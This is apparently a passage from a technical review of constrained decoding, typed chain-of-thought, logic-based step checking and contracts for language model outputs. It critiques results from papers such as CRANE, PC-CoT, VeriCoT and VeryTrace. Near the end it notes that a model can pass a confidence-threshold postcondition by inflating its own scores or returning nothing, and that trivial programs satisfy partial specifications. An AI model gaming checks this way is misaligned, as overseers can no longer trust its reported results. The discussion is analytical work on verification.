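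When the software blocks what a model would have written, the model has to continue with something it would seldom write, as in the refund example. Some runs then repeated the same tokens until they reached the time or token limit. For Gemma 2 2B at the low temperature, about 6% of the constrained HumanEval programs hit one of those limits, compared with 0.1% of the unconstrained ones. Training the models to write code that the software accepts narrowed the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores, but the constrained scores remained lower. Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, while its unconstrained score stayed at about 82%.

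To test whether incomplete rules were the cause, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for configuration files whose full grammar they could enforce. They then made the grammar incomplete by forbidding, one at a time, features that aren't needed to express the data. The table shows the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference solution.

| Rules enforced | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
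|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Full grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Full grammar, no comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Full grammar, no optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| Full grammar, no space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The full grammar helped the smallest model a great deal and did not hurt the others. Forbidding a single space that doesn't affect the file's meaning reduced the largest model's score almost to zero, mainly because 97% of its attempts ran out of time or tokens. Being large therefore does not protect a model from a rule that conflicts with its usual output. Anyone who writes such rules should compare them with the model's unconstrained output.

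### Rules about what the text describes

Even the full TOML grammar accepts a file that gives the same key two conflicting values. Biagiola and colleagues counted 66 such conflicts in 1,000 files from Qwen2.5 32B. Whether a key is acceptable depends on the file's earlier definitions, which a context-free grammar does not track.

*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) uses answer set grammars, which attach logical conditions to the rules of a context-free grammar. The paper's simplest example is strings with some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. A context-free grammar can put the letters in order but cannot keep all three counts equal. The answer set grammar computes the length of each run of letters and rejects the string if the lengths differ. During generation, the software keeps every partial analysis that fits the text so far and permits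 a token only if it can extend at least one of them without violating a condition.

The conditions can also include facts about a task. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, an agent stacks colored blocks with one hand. "Pick up the red block" is always grammatical, but the agent can do it only if its hand is empty. *SEM-CTRL* tracks the state of the hand and blocks after each action, so a plan cannot go from a full hand to an empty one without an action that empties it. Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to preventing drift in a premise, because it checks each new action against the results of earlier ones.

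A plan can obey all of these conditions and still never reach its goal, for instance by picking up and putting down the same block forever. Albinhassan and colleagues call obeying the conditions validity and reaching the goal correctness. For correctness they add a tree search, which tries many continuations and favors those that earn a high reward for the task. They report that with this method even models with about 1 billion parameters outperform o1-preview, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. The small models had the rules of the task and a reward signal to guide the search, so the comparison is not between models alone. Somebody also has to write those rules, and nothing else in the system will enforce a condition they omit, such as the requirement that the hand be empty. Checking the rules can take exponentially long in the worst case.

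### Whether formats make models reason worse

Constraints would be a poor remedy for drift if they made reasoning worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) reported that models lost accuracy when they had to reason inside a structured format such as JSON, which programs commonly use to exchange data. According to *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), Tam and colleagues attributed the loss to models becoming less able to reason under constrained decoding. The software company dottxt replied that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained settings was unfair.

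Banerjee and colleagues proved that one kind of constraint does limit what a model can compute. Their theorem concerns grammars that allow only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". Under such a grammar, a model writes no more than a fixed number of tokens, however long the question is. Earlier theoretical work had shown that circuits of a fixed depth can reproduce a single step of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, provided that its number of layers is fixed and its numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. The argument then runs as follows:

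1. With a fixed number of output tokens, the whole computation also fits into circuits of fixed depth, a class known as TC⁰.
2. One problem that probably lies outside this class is whether a path along one-way links leads from one point of a network to another. It lies inside only if TC⁰ equals a larger class, NL, and most experts believe that it does not.
3. So no model of this kind can solve the path problem for networks of every size if it must answer at once with "yes" or "no".
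4. With enough intermediate tokens, a suitable model can carry out any step-by-step computation, using one token for each step, and can then give the answer.

The limit in the theorem comes more from missing reasoning than from masking. A model that answers in one word at the user's request faces the same limit. The theorem also doesn't cover the case that started the dispute, a JSON object with a free text field for reasoning, because that format allows infinitely many outputs. Banerjee and colleagues leave infinite grammars as an open question.

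The *CRANE* algorithm lets the model reason freely before it gives a constrained answer. The model writes without constraints until it produces an opening marker, `<<`. The grammar then applies until the closing marker, `>>`, after which the model may write freely again. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of math word problems whose answers are formulas, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 29% right with constraints from the start, 29% with free reasoning and no constraints, and 38% with *CRANE*. Free reasoning without constraints produced many malformed formulas, and the answers constrained from the start averaged only 27 tokens, which left no room to reason. *CRANE* also did best at translating arguments into first-order logic.

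The same experiments include a condition with neither reasoning nor constraints. Adding constraints to that condition changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 percentage points across the nine models tested, so masking did little damage to answers given without reasoning. The difference between constrained answers without reasoning and *CRANE* was larger, at 3 to 18 points.

### Separating the request from the mask

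*The Format Tax* measures the two possible causes separately. Lee and colleagues gave models problems in math, science and logic. They first compared free-form answers with answers to a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX but did not enforce the format. They then kept that prompt and switched on the mask.

Across six open models, asking for a specific format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking tokens that would break the format lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it before any masking. The mask raised the share of answers in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%, so without it the models often failed to produce the format even though the request had lowered their accuracy.

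The likely reason is that a request for a format changes how much a model writes before it answers. In about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, whether it grew or shrank. This is a correlation, but the results of two remedies that separate reasoning from formatting are consistent with the explanation. When a model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in two. When it reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before giving the structured answer, accuracy improved in 43 and worsened in 11.

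Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it, so the 2024 finding should not be generalized to all language models. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether special training explains the difference.

The average loss from masking is small, but some individual losses are large. On the math problems in JSON, Qwen3 32B lost 6.8 points without masking and 12.7 with it. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on math when asked for XML and 59.4 points when the mask enforced XML. Instead of an answer, it wrote placeholder text saying it would solve the problem. Its predecessor did not have this difficulty, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

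Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, later argued that masking does no harm at all if everything else stays the same. Their proof fixes the prompt, the required format and the reasoning that precedes the answer. Let p be the model's probability of writing the correct answer after that reasoning, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the sums left after masking at each of the answer's T tokens. With masking, the probability of the correct answer becomes:

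p / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each of these sums is at most 1, so dividing by them cannot lower the probability. The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that the scorer rejects any answer in the wrong format.

The refund example shows that masking can still distort the output when this is true. For "full refund", the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.9, so its probability rises from 36% to 0.36 / 0.9, or 40%. If a program that accepts only the two permitted answers does the scoring, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. A person reading the answers would also have accepted "no charge" and "full reimbursement", and so would have counted the model right 94% of the time before masking and 40% after it. Masking also replaced visible failures, which the form would have rejected, with wrong answers that look normal.

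The two 2026 studies scored answers differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted text, and on math problems they had another model judge whether the answer was equivalent to the correct one. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not extract it. They also tested rules that restricted more than the format. For example, when a model had to join the last letters of four names, the rule required exactly four letters. Applying format and length rules together to the same reasoning raised accuracy by 1 to 6 points in six models. In separate tests, rules about the answer's content gave more consistent gains than rules about format alone.

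| Work | What changes | What stays fixed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | Free reasoning or reasoning inside a format | Model and question | Lower inside the format |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Room to reason before a constrained answer | Model, question and answer grammar | 3 to 18 points higher with room |
| Lee and colleagues, first comparison | Request for a format | Model and question | 3.9 points lower |
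| Lee and colleagues, second comparison | Mask | Model, question and prompt | 1.6 points lower |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mask on the final answer | Model, question, prompt, format and reasoning | 1 to 6 points higher on the four-name task |

The evidence supports letting a model reason freely and masking only its final answer, under rules that permit every correct answer and match the way the model normally writes. It does not support a general claim that masking is harmless. The proof does not apply to constraints on the reasoning itself, and Nguyen and colleagues say the effect of such constraints cannot be predicted in general. In their tests, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" mostly helped, but it lowered the score of Qwen3.5-4B on a set of competition problems by 6.6%.

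Applying the grammar only to the final answer limits what constrained decoding can do about drift. A term or premise can change its meaning anywhere in the unconstrained reasoning, and the model can then state a wrong conclusion in a form that satisfies the grammar. Catching the change earlier would require checking the steps of the argument.

### Well typed but about the wrong thing

Type rules also miss some errors in the text they do cover. Biagiola and colleagues give an example from HumanEval in which a model must count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without constraints, the model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. With constraints, the software blocked that name because the definition had not yet appeared. The model had already written `is`, so it continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number".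 It then wrote a helper function that the program never calls.

Both `isPalindrome` and `isNaN` take a number and return true or false, so they have the same type and the type checker accepted either one. The finished program compiled but no longer tested for palindromes. In this case the constraint itself caused the program to drift from its task.

The refund rule from the first section has the same weakness. A function that checks whether 30 days have passed takes a date, so it accepts the date of purchase as readily as the date of delivery. A programmer could give the two dates distinct types, and the type checker would then reject the wrong one. But if the model also assigns the types, it can mislabel a date as easily as a price per kilo, and the program will still pass the check.

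## Type checks on the steps of an argument

Type checkers were built for programs, but a correspondence between logic and programming lets them check arguments too. If every step in a chain of thought has types, a checker can reject a step that uses an earlier result as the wrong type, before the error reaches the answer.

### Propositions as types

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. The implication "if P then Q" corresponds to the function type P → Q, so proving it means writing a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of each. Proof assistants such as Lean use this correspondence to check a proof by type checking a program.

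Suppose that a shop has two rules about parcels, each treated as a function:

- f : Lost → Refund ("if the parcel is lost, the shop owes a refund")
- g : Refund → Notice ("if the shop owes a refund, it must notify the bank")

We want to prove Lost → Notice, that the shop must notify the bank if the parcel is lost. The proof is a program that takes p, the evidence that the parcel is lost, and returns g(f(p)). The checker goes through it from the inside out:

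1. By assumption, p has type Lost.
2. f takes Lost and returns Refund, so f(p) has type Refund.
3. g takes Refund and returns Notice, so g(f(p)) has type Notice.
4. The whole program takes Lost and returns Notice, so its type is the proposition we wanted to prove.

Now suppose "refund" means store credit in the first rule and a card payment in the second. If the two senses have separate types, f returns Credit but g requires CardPayment, so the checker rejects line 3. If they share a type, the program passes, just as the "man" syllogism did when both senses had the same symbol.

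### Proof-Carrying Chain-of-Thought

Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, applied this idea to arithmetic word problems with a method called Proof-Carrying Chain-of-Thought, or PC-CoT. OpenAI's GPT-5 writes a short program for each problem, listing the numbers it takes from the text, the operations it performs on them and the answer. Each step has to fit a rule schema, which gives the types that go in and come out. With ℚ for the rational numbers, three of the schemas are:

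- Extract-Number: String → ℚ
- Compute-Add: ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
- Therefore: ℚ → Answer

Numbers also have units, such as "count" and "usd" (US dollars). Addition requires both numbers to have the same unit, multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and dividing by dollars is invalid.

Software then turns the program into a typed reasoning graph. Some nodes hold values and others hold operations, with arrows running from an operation's inputs to the operation and on to its result. Four measures describe the graph:

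| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of steps that receive a type and enter the graph |
| Evidence Validity Rate (EVR) | Share of steps that have the inputs their rule requires |
| Unit Validity Ratio (UVR) | Share of arithmetic operations with consistent units |
| Path Exists (PE) | 1 if typed steps connect the problem's numbers to the answer, otherwise 0 |

The relaxed gate certifies a run if a path exists and its EVR is at least 0.30. The strict gate requires a path, an EVR and UVR of at least 0.80, and mutually consistent numbers. GPT-5 attempts each problem several times, and the system selects the most common answer among the certified runs, whereas ordinary voting (self-consistency) counts every run. If no run passes the gate, the system abstains.

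These types are much less specific than the propositions in the parcel example. Addition and subtraction both take two numbers and return a number, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the type. Under the correspondence, a program of type ℚ proves only that some rational number exists. To prove that 187 is the number of raspberries on a bush, a program would need a type that describes the bush.

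### Counting raspberries

Perrier works through a problem about a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries each and 67 loose ones. The program multiplies 6 by 20 to get 120, then adds 67 to get 187. Every number has the unit "count", all four measures equal 1, and the run passes both gates.

A program that adds 6 and 67 and answers 73 also passes both gates. It adds a count to a count, its arithmetic is correct, and a path leads from the problem's numbers to the answer. Finer units would reject it:

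| Step | With "count" only | With clusters and fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 20 = 120 | Accepted | Accepted: cluster × fruit per cluster = fruit |
| 120 + 67 = 187 | Accepted | Accepted: fruit + fruit = fruit |
| 6 + 67 = 73 | Accepted | Rejected: cluster + fruit |
| 120 − 67 = 53 | Accepted | Accepted, although it is wrong |

The usual algebra of units explains the difference. As *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) describes, each quantity has a list of exponents, and multiplying two quantities adds their lists. If the exponent for fruit comes first and the one for cluster second, 6 clusters has (0, 1) and 20 fruit per cluster has (1, −1). Multiplying them gives (1, 0), which is fruit. Addition requires identical lists, so 6 clusters and 67 fruit cannot be added. PC-CoT's rule that count × count = count fits this algebra only if every exponent of "count" is zero, which makes a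 count a plain number with no unit to check.

*Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving* (Roy and Roth, 2016), which predates chain-of-thought prompting, describes a solver that recognizes rates like "fruit per cluster" and uses them to choose operations. In one problem, Isabel has 66 flowers, 10 of them wilt, and she puts 8 in each bouquet. The 66 and the 10 have the same unit, so the solver can subtract one from the other. The 8 is in flowers per bouquet and the answer must be in bouquets, so the solver divides the remaining 56 flowers by 8 and gets 7. On 831 problems, adding unit information raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.7%. Most of the gain came from problems where the earlier solver had chosen an operation that didn't fit the units.

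The right labels depend on the question. In another of Roy and Roth's examples, Melanie picks 7 plums and 4 oranges, then gives away 3 plums. A solver must keep plums and oranges apart to find how many plums she has left, but the version that didn't track units added the oranges. In another problem, a debate team of 26 boys and 46 girls is split into groups of 9. If boys and girls had separate types, a checker would reject the correct sum of 72 unless someone had also declared that both are students.

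A wrong label can also make correct reasoning fail a type check. In Perrier's example of a unit error, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The program labels the 60 as a count, so the strict gate rejects the run for subtracting a count from dollars, although the total of $940 is right. Perrier presents this as reasoning with an invalid step, but the problem gives the amount in dollars, so only the label is wrong. The relaxed gate accepts the same run because it does not check units.

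### What the GSM8K results support

Perrier tested PC-CoT on 199 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. PC-CoT got 69.8% right with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict one. The baseline, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning, got 19.6%. Because PC-CoT wrote out every calculation, the relaxed gate's 50-point gain combines the effect of the types with the much simpler effect of showing the work. A fair test would compare PC-CoT with ordinary chains of thought using the same number of votes.

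Abstentions count as errors in these scores. From the percentages and the number of problems with at least one certified run, we can work out what happened to all 199:

| Gate | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 139 | 1 | 59 |
| Strict | 108 | 4 | 87 |

PC-CoT was almost always right when it answered, and the strict gate's lower score comes almost entirely from its extra abstentions. On these figures, the strict gate was no more reliable, since it made more errors while answering fewer problems. Extra abstentions could be worthwhile where a wrong answer does serious harm, but only if they make the remaining answers more reliable.

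The results for individual runs are harder to reconcile. The relaxed gate accepted 586 runs, of which 511 were right, and rejected 614, of which 251 were right. Before any filtering, then, 762 of the 1,200 runs (63.5%) were right. But Perrier reports that voting over all runs without certification got only 35.7% of the problems right, and attributes the 34-point gap between that and the full method to certified voting.

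Those two figures can't both be right if each problem had three runs, as the paper describes. Two correct runs out of three would win the vote, so a problem that voting got wrong had at most one correct run. At most 35.7% + 64.3% / 3, or 57.1%, of the runs could therefore have been correct. Three runs on each of 199 problems would also make 597 runs, not 1,200. With six runs per problem, both figures are possible, but only if nearly all the votes that went wrong were close and the wrong runs usually agreed on the same answer. The run table and the vote may come from different experiments, or one of them may contain an error.

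If 63.5% is right, most of the improvement over the baseline probably came from writing out the calculation. The gates still separated good runs from bad ones, as 87.2% of the runs that the relaxed gate accepted were correct, compared with 40.9% of those it rejected. But that gate does not check units, and Perrier mentions that the model's output was often cut off, so some of the separation may come from the gate rejecting incomplete programs.

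The method scored 41.2% without type checking and 52.3% without the path requirement. It scored 48.9% when the model had to follow a rigid grammar, against 69.8% with softer guidance, such as hints and adjusted token probabilities. Perrier found that the rigid grammar greatly reduced the number of usable runs, much as masking did when the rules conflicted with a model's normal output. These scores appear in the same table as the doubtful 35.7%, so they may also be unreliable.

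Perrier estimates that only about 40% to 60% of correct answers come with completely typed reasoning, and attributes the limit to implicit steps, leaps of common sense and computations that don't divide into parts. In the run table, 471 of the 762 correct runs, or 62%, passed the strict gate. The type system also causes part of this limit. For example, finding how many $3 tickets someone can buy with $12 means dividing dollars by dollars, which PC-CoT's rules forbid.

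A typed program can also differ from the prose it is supposed to represent. When Perrier compared the two, 43% of runs matched completely, 38% matched partly and 19% had significant structural differences. For that 19%, we learn little about the written argument by checking the program. A match does not prove trace faithfulness, which means that the text reflects the computation inside the model. Perrier accepts that the text may not drive that computation.

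### How many errors involve units

Unit checks may catch few of the errors in models' technical work. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, experts read 137 wrong answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and found almost no errors in units or dimensions. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests whether models can find planted errors in medical physics calculations. Of its 150 errors, 14 are unit errors, 34 are arithmetic errors, 44 are omitted factors and 58 are wrong formulas or quantities. Its designers chose that mix, so it does not show how often models make each kind of error.

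Unit checks could also catch some of the wrong formulas, because a wrong formula may give a result in the wrong unit. They can't catch a missing factor that has no unit. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) gives the example of 4π.

When a unit error does occur, a model may fail to correct it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes an experiment in which models continued chains of thought that contained inserted errors. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did not correct one inserted unit error and answered 9,600 seconds to a question that asked for minutes. A checker that required the answer to be in minutes would have rejected that answer. But neither benchmark counts errors such as confusing clusters with fruit, so the value of finer types remains unmeasured.

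### Checking whether each step follows

Later systems mostly test whether a step follows from earlier ones, which can catch errors that unit checks miss. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a chain of thought into first-order logic and checks it with the solver Z3. The formulas also have types. In one example, the translation declares a type for people and a function that takes a person and returns a birth year, so a formula cannot apply that function to a year.

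The system handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step, using symbols it has already declared where possible and declaring new ones where necessary.
2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts what the system has accepted so far. If it does, the system reports a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what the system has accepted. If it does, the system accepts the step.
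4. If the formula neither follows nor contradicts anything, a language model proposes missing premises from the source document or common sense. The system reports the step as ungrounded if it still doesn't follow.

In the example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent. The model states in its chain of thought that he is at most 18 in 2023, but this follows from his birth year only after the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Under the source document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit, so it then follows that Charlie qualifies.

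The system would not report a contradiction if the step had claimed that Charlie was at most 15, although Feng and colleagues say it would. Their premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the two formulas can both be true. Z3 would find that the claim does not follow, and the model would then look for another premise to support it. The translation would also need a lower limit on Charlie's age to produce a contradiction.

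Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, Feng and colleagues tested the system on invented sets of rules, biomedical questions and tax law:

| Dataset | Chains that passed (%) | Right answers among those (%) | Right answers overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (invented rules) | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

Passing the check is good evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter but adds only about 3 points on BioASQ. Most chains fail the check, though many of them still have the right answer. When the system could not add premises, only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of chains passed, which shows that ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated.

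The model could also revise a failed chain using the solver's feedback. This raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but changed overall accuracy by less than 2 points on each dataset. The revisions mostly made chains easier to verify without correcting their answers.

The added premises can help expose drift. If the two senses of "man" in the syllogism have separate symbols, the system has to write out the missing premise, where a reader can reject it. But the translator is instructed to use existing symbols where it can, so it could give both senses the same one. The argument would then pass without the extra premise. A model may also propose a bad premise and accept it. When Feng and colleagues had a language model judge the common-sense premises for tax law, it rated 83.9% of them acceptable.

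Some systems check only for contradictions. *SymStep* (2026) describes a checker for puzzles such as working out which person has which color. If the model claims that Alice has red, the checker rules out red for everyone else and reports an error if someone has no possible color left. It also accepts a claim the model made up if the claim fits everything accepted so far. A premise whose meaning has changed can pass in the same way.

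### What a failed check means

A step can fail even when its reasoning is sound. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) applied a similar check to 386 arguments that people had written step by step, citing the premises for each step. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps, and Z3 tested whether each followed from its cited premises. Only 202 of the arguments (52.3%) passed in full.

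Z3 could test 1,305 steps, and 230 did not follow from their cited premises. But 191 of those did follow from the problem's full set of premises, so most failures came from incomplete citations. For example, one step concluded that some German politician had belonged to two parliaments. It cited the premise about the parliaments but not the premise that the man was a German politician. Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to translation errors and 7 to errors in the dataset.

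They also checked 50 of the steps that had passed and found that 46 were faithful translations. Of the other four, three stated more than the original sentence and one treated a property as an individual. A step can therefore pass even when its translation changes the meaning, though this happened in only a small share of the sample.

*Prove What You Can* (2026) accounts for the ambiguity of failure. Its system keeps the steps that a theorem prover can derive from their cited support and leaves out the rest without counting them against the model. The share of steps that pass helps predict whether the answer is reliable.

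### Mixing programs and language models as checkers

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) assigns types to the steps instead of the quantities. A COMPUTE step contains a calculation that a program can run, an ASSUME step cites something from the problem, a DEDUCE step names a pattern of inference, and a CONCLUDE step gives the answer. Programs check the calculations and the references between steps, while a language model judges the inferences that programs cannot check. If the checks find an error, the original model gets a report on where it occurred and tries again, up to five times.

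To guard against drift in premises, the method uses one call to a language model to extract the problem's facts and constraints, and then a second call to translate the reasoning. A single call that handled both might leave out a constraint that the reasoning had broken. Separating the calls raised success on a set of robot planning tasks from 88.4% to 94.7% but lowered accuracy on questions about family relationships from 70.7% to 69.3%.

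The clearest results come from Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, because the same model did the reasoning, translation and auditing. The table compares *VeryTrace* with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model generates questions about its own draft.

| Task | Reasoning alone (%) | Chain-of-Verification (%) | *VeryTrace* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 competition math | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Robot planning | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
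| Family relationships | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

On AIME, the gain over reasoning alone is only two problems out of 30. The gain in planning is much larger, and planning gives programs more to check, such as whether the robot enters a forbidden square. On family relationships, where nearly every step depends on the meaning of words, *VeryTrace* has no advantage over Chain-of-Verification. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that the gain depends on how much programs can check. The weaker models they tested often gained more, which may be partly because the stronger Qwen model did the translating and auditing for them.

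*VeryTrace* does not check units. If a COMPUTE step adds 6 clusters to 67 raspberries, the arithmetic check passes because 6 + 67 is 73. The audit of the final answer might still detect the mistake, but Zhong and colleagues instruct the auditing model to assume that all earlier claims are valid.

Step checks can also be used to train a model. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write a formal record beside each piece of prose reasoning. The record gives the step's number, the earlier steps it depends on, the rule it uses and its conclusion in a formal language. A prover checks every record. For a right answer, the model gets a reward of 1.0 if all steps pass but only 0.3 if any step fails. Chen and colleagues had first asked the model for complete proofs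 in Lean, but few compiled, and those that did often didn't match the prose.

The prover checks only the formal records, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these may not cover all of the reasoning. If a sentence in the prose uses a word in a new sense and the records omit that sentence, the model can still receive the full reward.

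## Specifications of what a result must satisfy

A specification sets conditions on a result, not on the reasoning that led to it. If a word changes meaning during the reasoning, checking the result against the specification reveals the change only when the result breaks one of those conditions. How much drift a specification stops therefore depends on which conditions it includes.

### Preconditions and postconditions

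The usual notation is {P} C {Q}, known as a Hoare triple, where C is a piece of a program. It means that if the precondition P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true at the end. The triple doesn't cover runs that start when P is false.

Suppose that a shop deducts a return fee from each refund:

- P: 0 ≤ fee ≤ price
- C: refund := price − fee
- Q: 0 ≤ refund ≤ price

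The shop's software can check Q while it runs. For an $80 order with a $5 fee, it computes a refund of $75 and confirms that 75 is between 0 and 80. This check covers only that order. To prove the triple, we replace "refund" in Q with the expression that C assigns to it, which gives 0 ≤ price − fee ≤ price. The left inequality follows from fee ≤ price and the right one from 0 ≤ fee, and P contains both conditions. So Q holds for every order that meets P.

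When C is a call to a language model, there is no such expression to substitute. Software that uses models generally has to check each result as it arrives.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

A sorting program might have the postcondition "the output list is in order", meaning that no item is greater than the next one. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof takes one line, because an empty list has no neighboring items to compare. More testing doesn't help either. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on specifying programs that models write, recommends testing on thousands of random inputs, but its sample test for a sorting function compares each item with the next, so the empty-list program would pass every time.

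Adding "and has the same elements as the input" rules that program out, but the phrase is ambiguous about repeated items. The table shows four possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Output | In order | Same length | Same elements, ignoring repeats | Same elements, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No | No | No |
| [0, 0, 0] | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 1, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
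| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) calls a postcondition partial if it captures only part of what the program is meant to do. Partial postconditions can still reveal bugs. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. The danger is in mistaking a proof that a program satisfies a partial postcondition for a proof that the program is correct.

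*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FVAPPS, an older set of problems with automatically generated specifications. The program has to find the fewest coins needed to win every vote in an election, where each voter either takes a payment or joins for free once enough others have. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative, stay below an upper limit, and be zero in some simple cases. A program that always returns 0 meets these conditions, and Lean accepts the proof that it does.

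Programmers can also put a specification into a dependent type, which is a type that depends on a value. For example, the type of a matrix multiplication can require the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a Lean function that deletes the item at position k of a list, counting from 0. The function also takes a proof that k is less than the list's length. The type of that proof depends on the list and k, so nobody can supply one for position 5 of a five-item list.

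In the same way, a sorting function's type could require it to return a list together with a proof that the list is in order and contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The type checker would then reject a program that always returns an empty list, which it would accept if the type required only that the list be in order.

### From the wish to the condition

Suppose a model turns the earlier rule, which allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, into the postcondition "approve the request if and only if it comes at most 30 days after purchase". The model then writes a program, proves that it meets the postcondition, and derives a set of tests from the postcondition. A customer whose parcel took 10 days to arrive asks for a refund 35 days after purchase. Only 25 days have passed since delivery, so the shop owes the refund, but the program refuses it. The proof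 and the tests don't expose the error because they check the program against the postcondition, not the shop's rule.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that translation by language models makes formal specifications easier to produce but leaves a gap in meaning that nobody has closed. One of the tools it describes, NL2Spec, prompts the user to clarify ambiguous requirements. That would help with the phrase "the same elements", but it might not help with the refund rule, which is already clear that the 30 days start at delivery.

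### Contracts around a model call

Design by Contract, which Bertrand Meyer introduced with the programming language Eiffel, attaches preconditions and postconditions to the parts of a program. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, applies the idea to language models. A programmer declares types for the input and output of a call and writes the conditions as code. The software then works through these steps:

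1. It checks that the input has the declared type.
2. It checks the precondition. If this fails and the programmer has allowed repairs, a model tries to correct the input.
3. It carries out an intermediate step on the input, if the programmer has defined one.
4. The model generates an output of the declared type.
5. The software checks the postcondition. If this fails and repairs are on, it puts the error message into a new prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Earlier error messages stay in the prompt so that the model does not repeat the same mistakes.

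The programmer's own function runs afterwards, whether or not the contract succeeded. After a failure it can return the model's raw output or a safe default of the right type. Leoveanu-Condrei sees an advantage in the fact that a failed contract never stops the system. But an output that failed its check can have the same form as one that passed, so the rest of the program has to check a separate success flag before using it.

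The paper offers a design but no measurements. It defines a contract's success rate as the share of runs in which every condition passes, and proposes estimating this rate by sorting the conditions into groups and multiplying the groups' success rates. This treats the groups as independent. With three groups that each pass in 90% of runs, the estimate is 73%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 70%, if the groups never fail together, to 90%, if they always do.

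Even an exact success rate would measure only how often outputs satisfy the contract. Leoveanu-Condrei suggests that two agents satisfying the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. This is true by definition, but if the contract requires only that the output be in order, a program that sorts its input is equivalent to one that always returns an empty list.

*Taming Uncertainty*, which the same author wrote as futurisold, walks through a contract for extracting relationships from the terms of service of X, the social network. The model gives each relationship a confidence score, and the postcondition requires every score to reach a threshold. Since the model supplies the scores, it can pass by writing a higher number, and the error message after a failure includes the threshold. The postcondition also passes if the model returns no relationships. That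 is right for a passage that contains none, but the check cannot distinguish such a passage from one the model failed to understand.

Some conditions have no simple test in code. For example, a programmer might want an answer about a contract to use "Trademarks" only in the contract's defined sense, and might ask a second model to check this. But the second model also has to interpret the text, and it can misread the term. If both models give the word its everyday meaning, a wrong answer passes. If only the second model does, it rejects the right answer, and the retries push the first model toward the wrong one.

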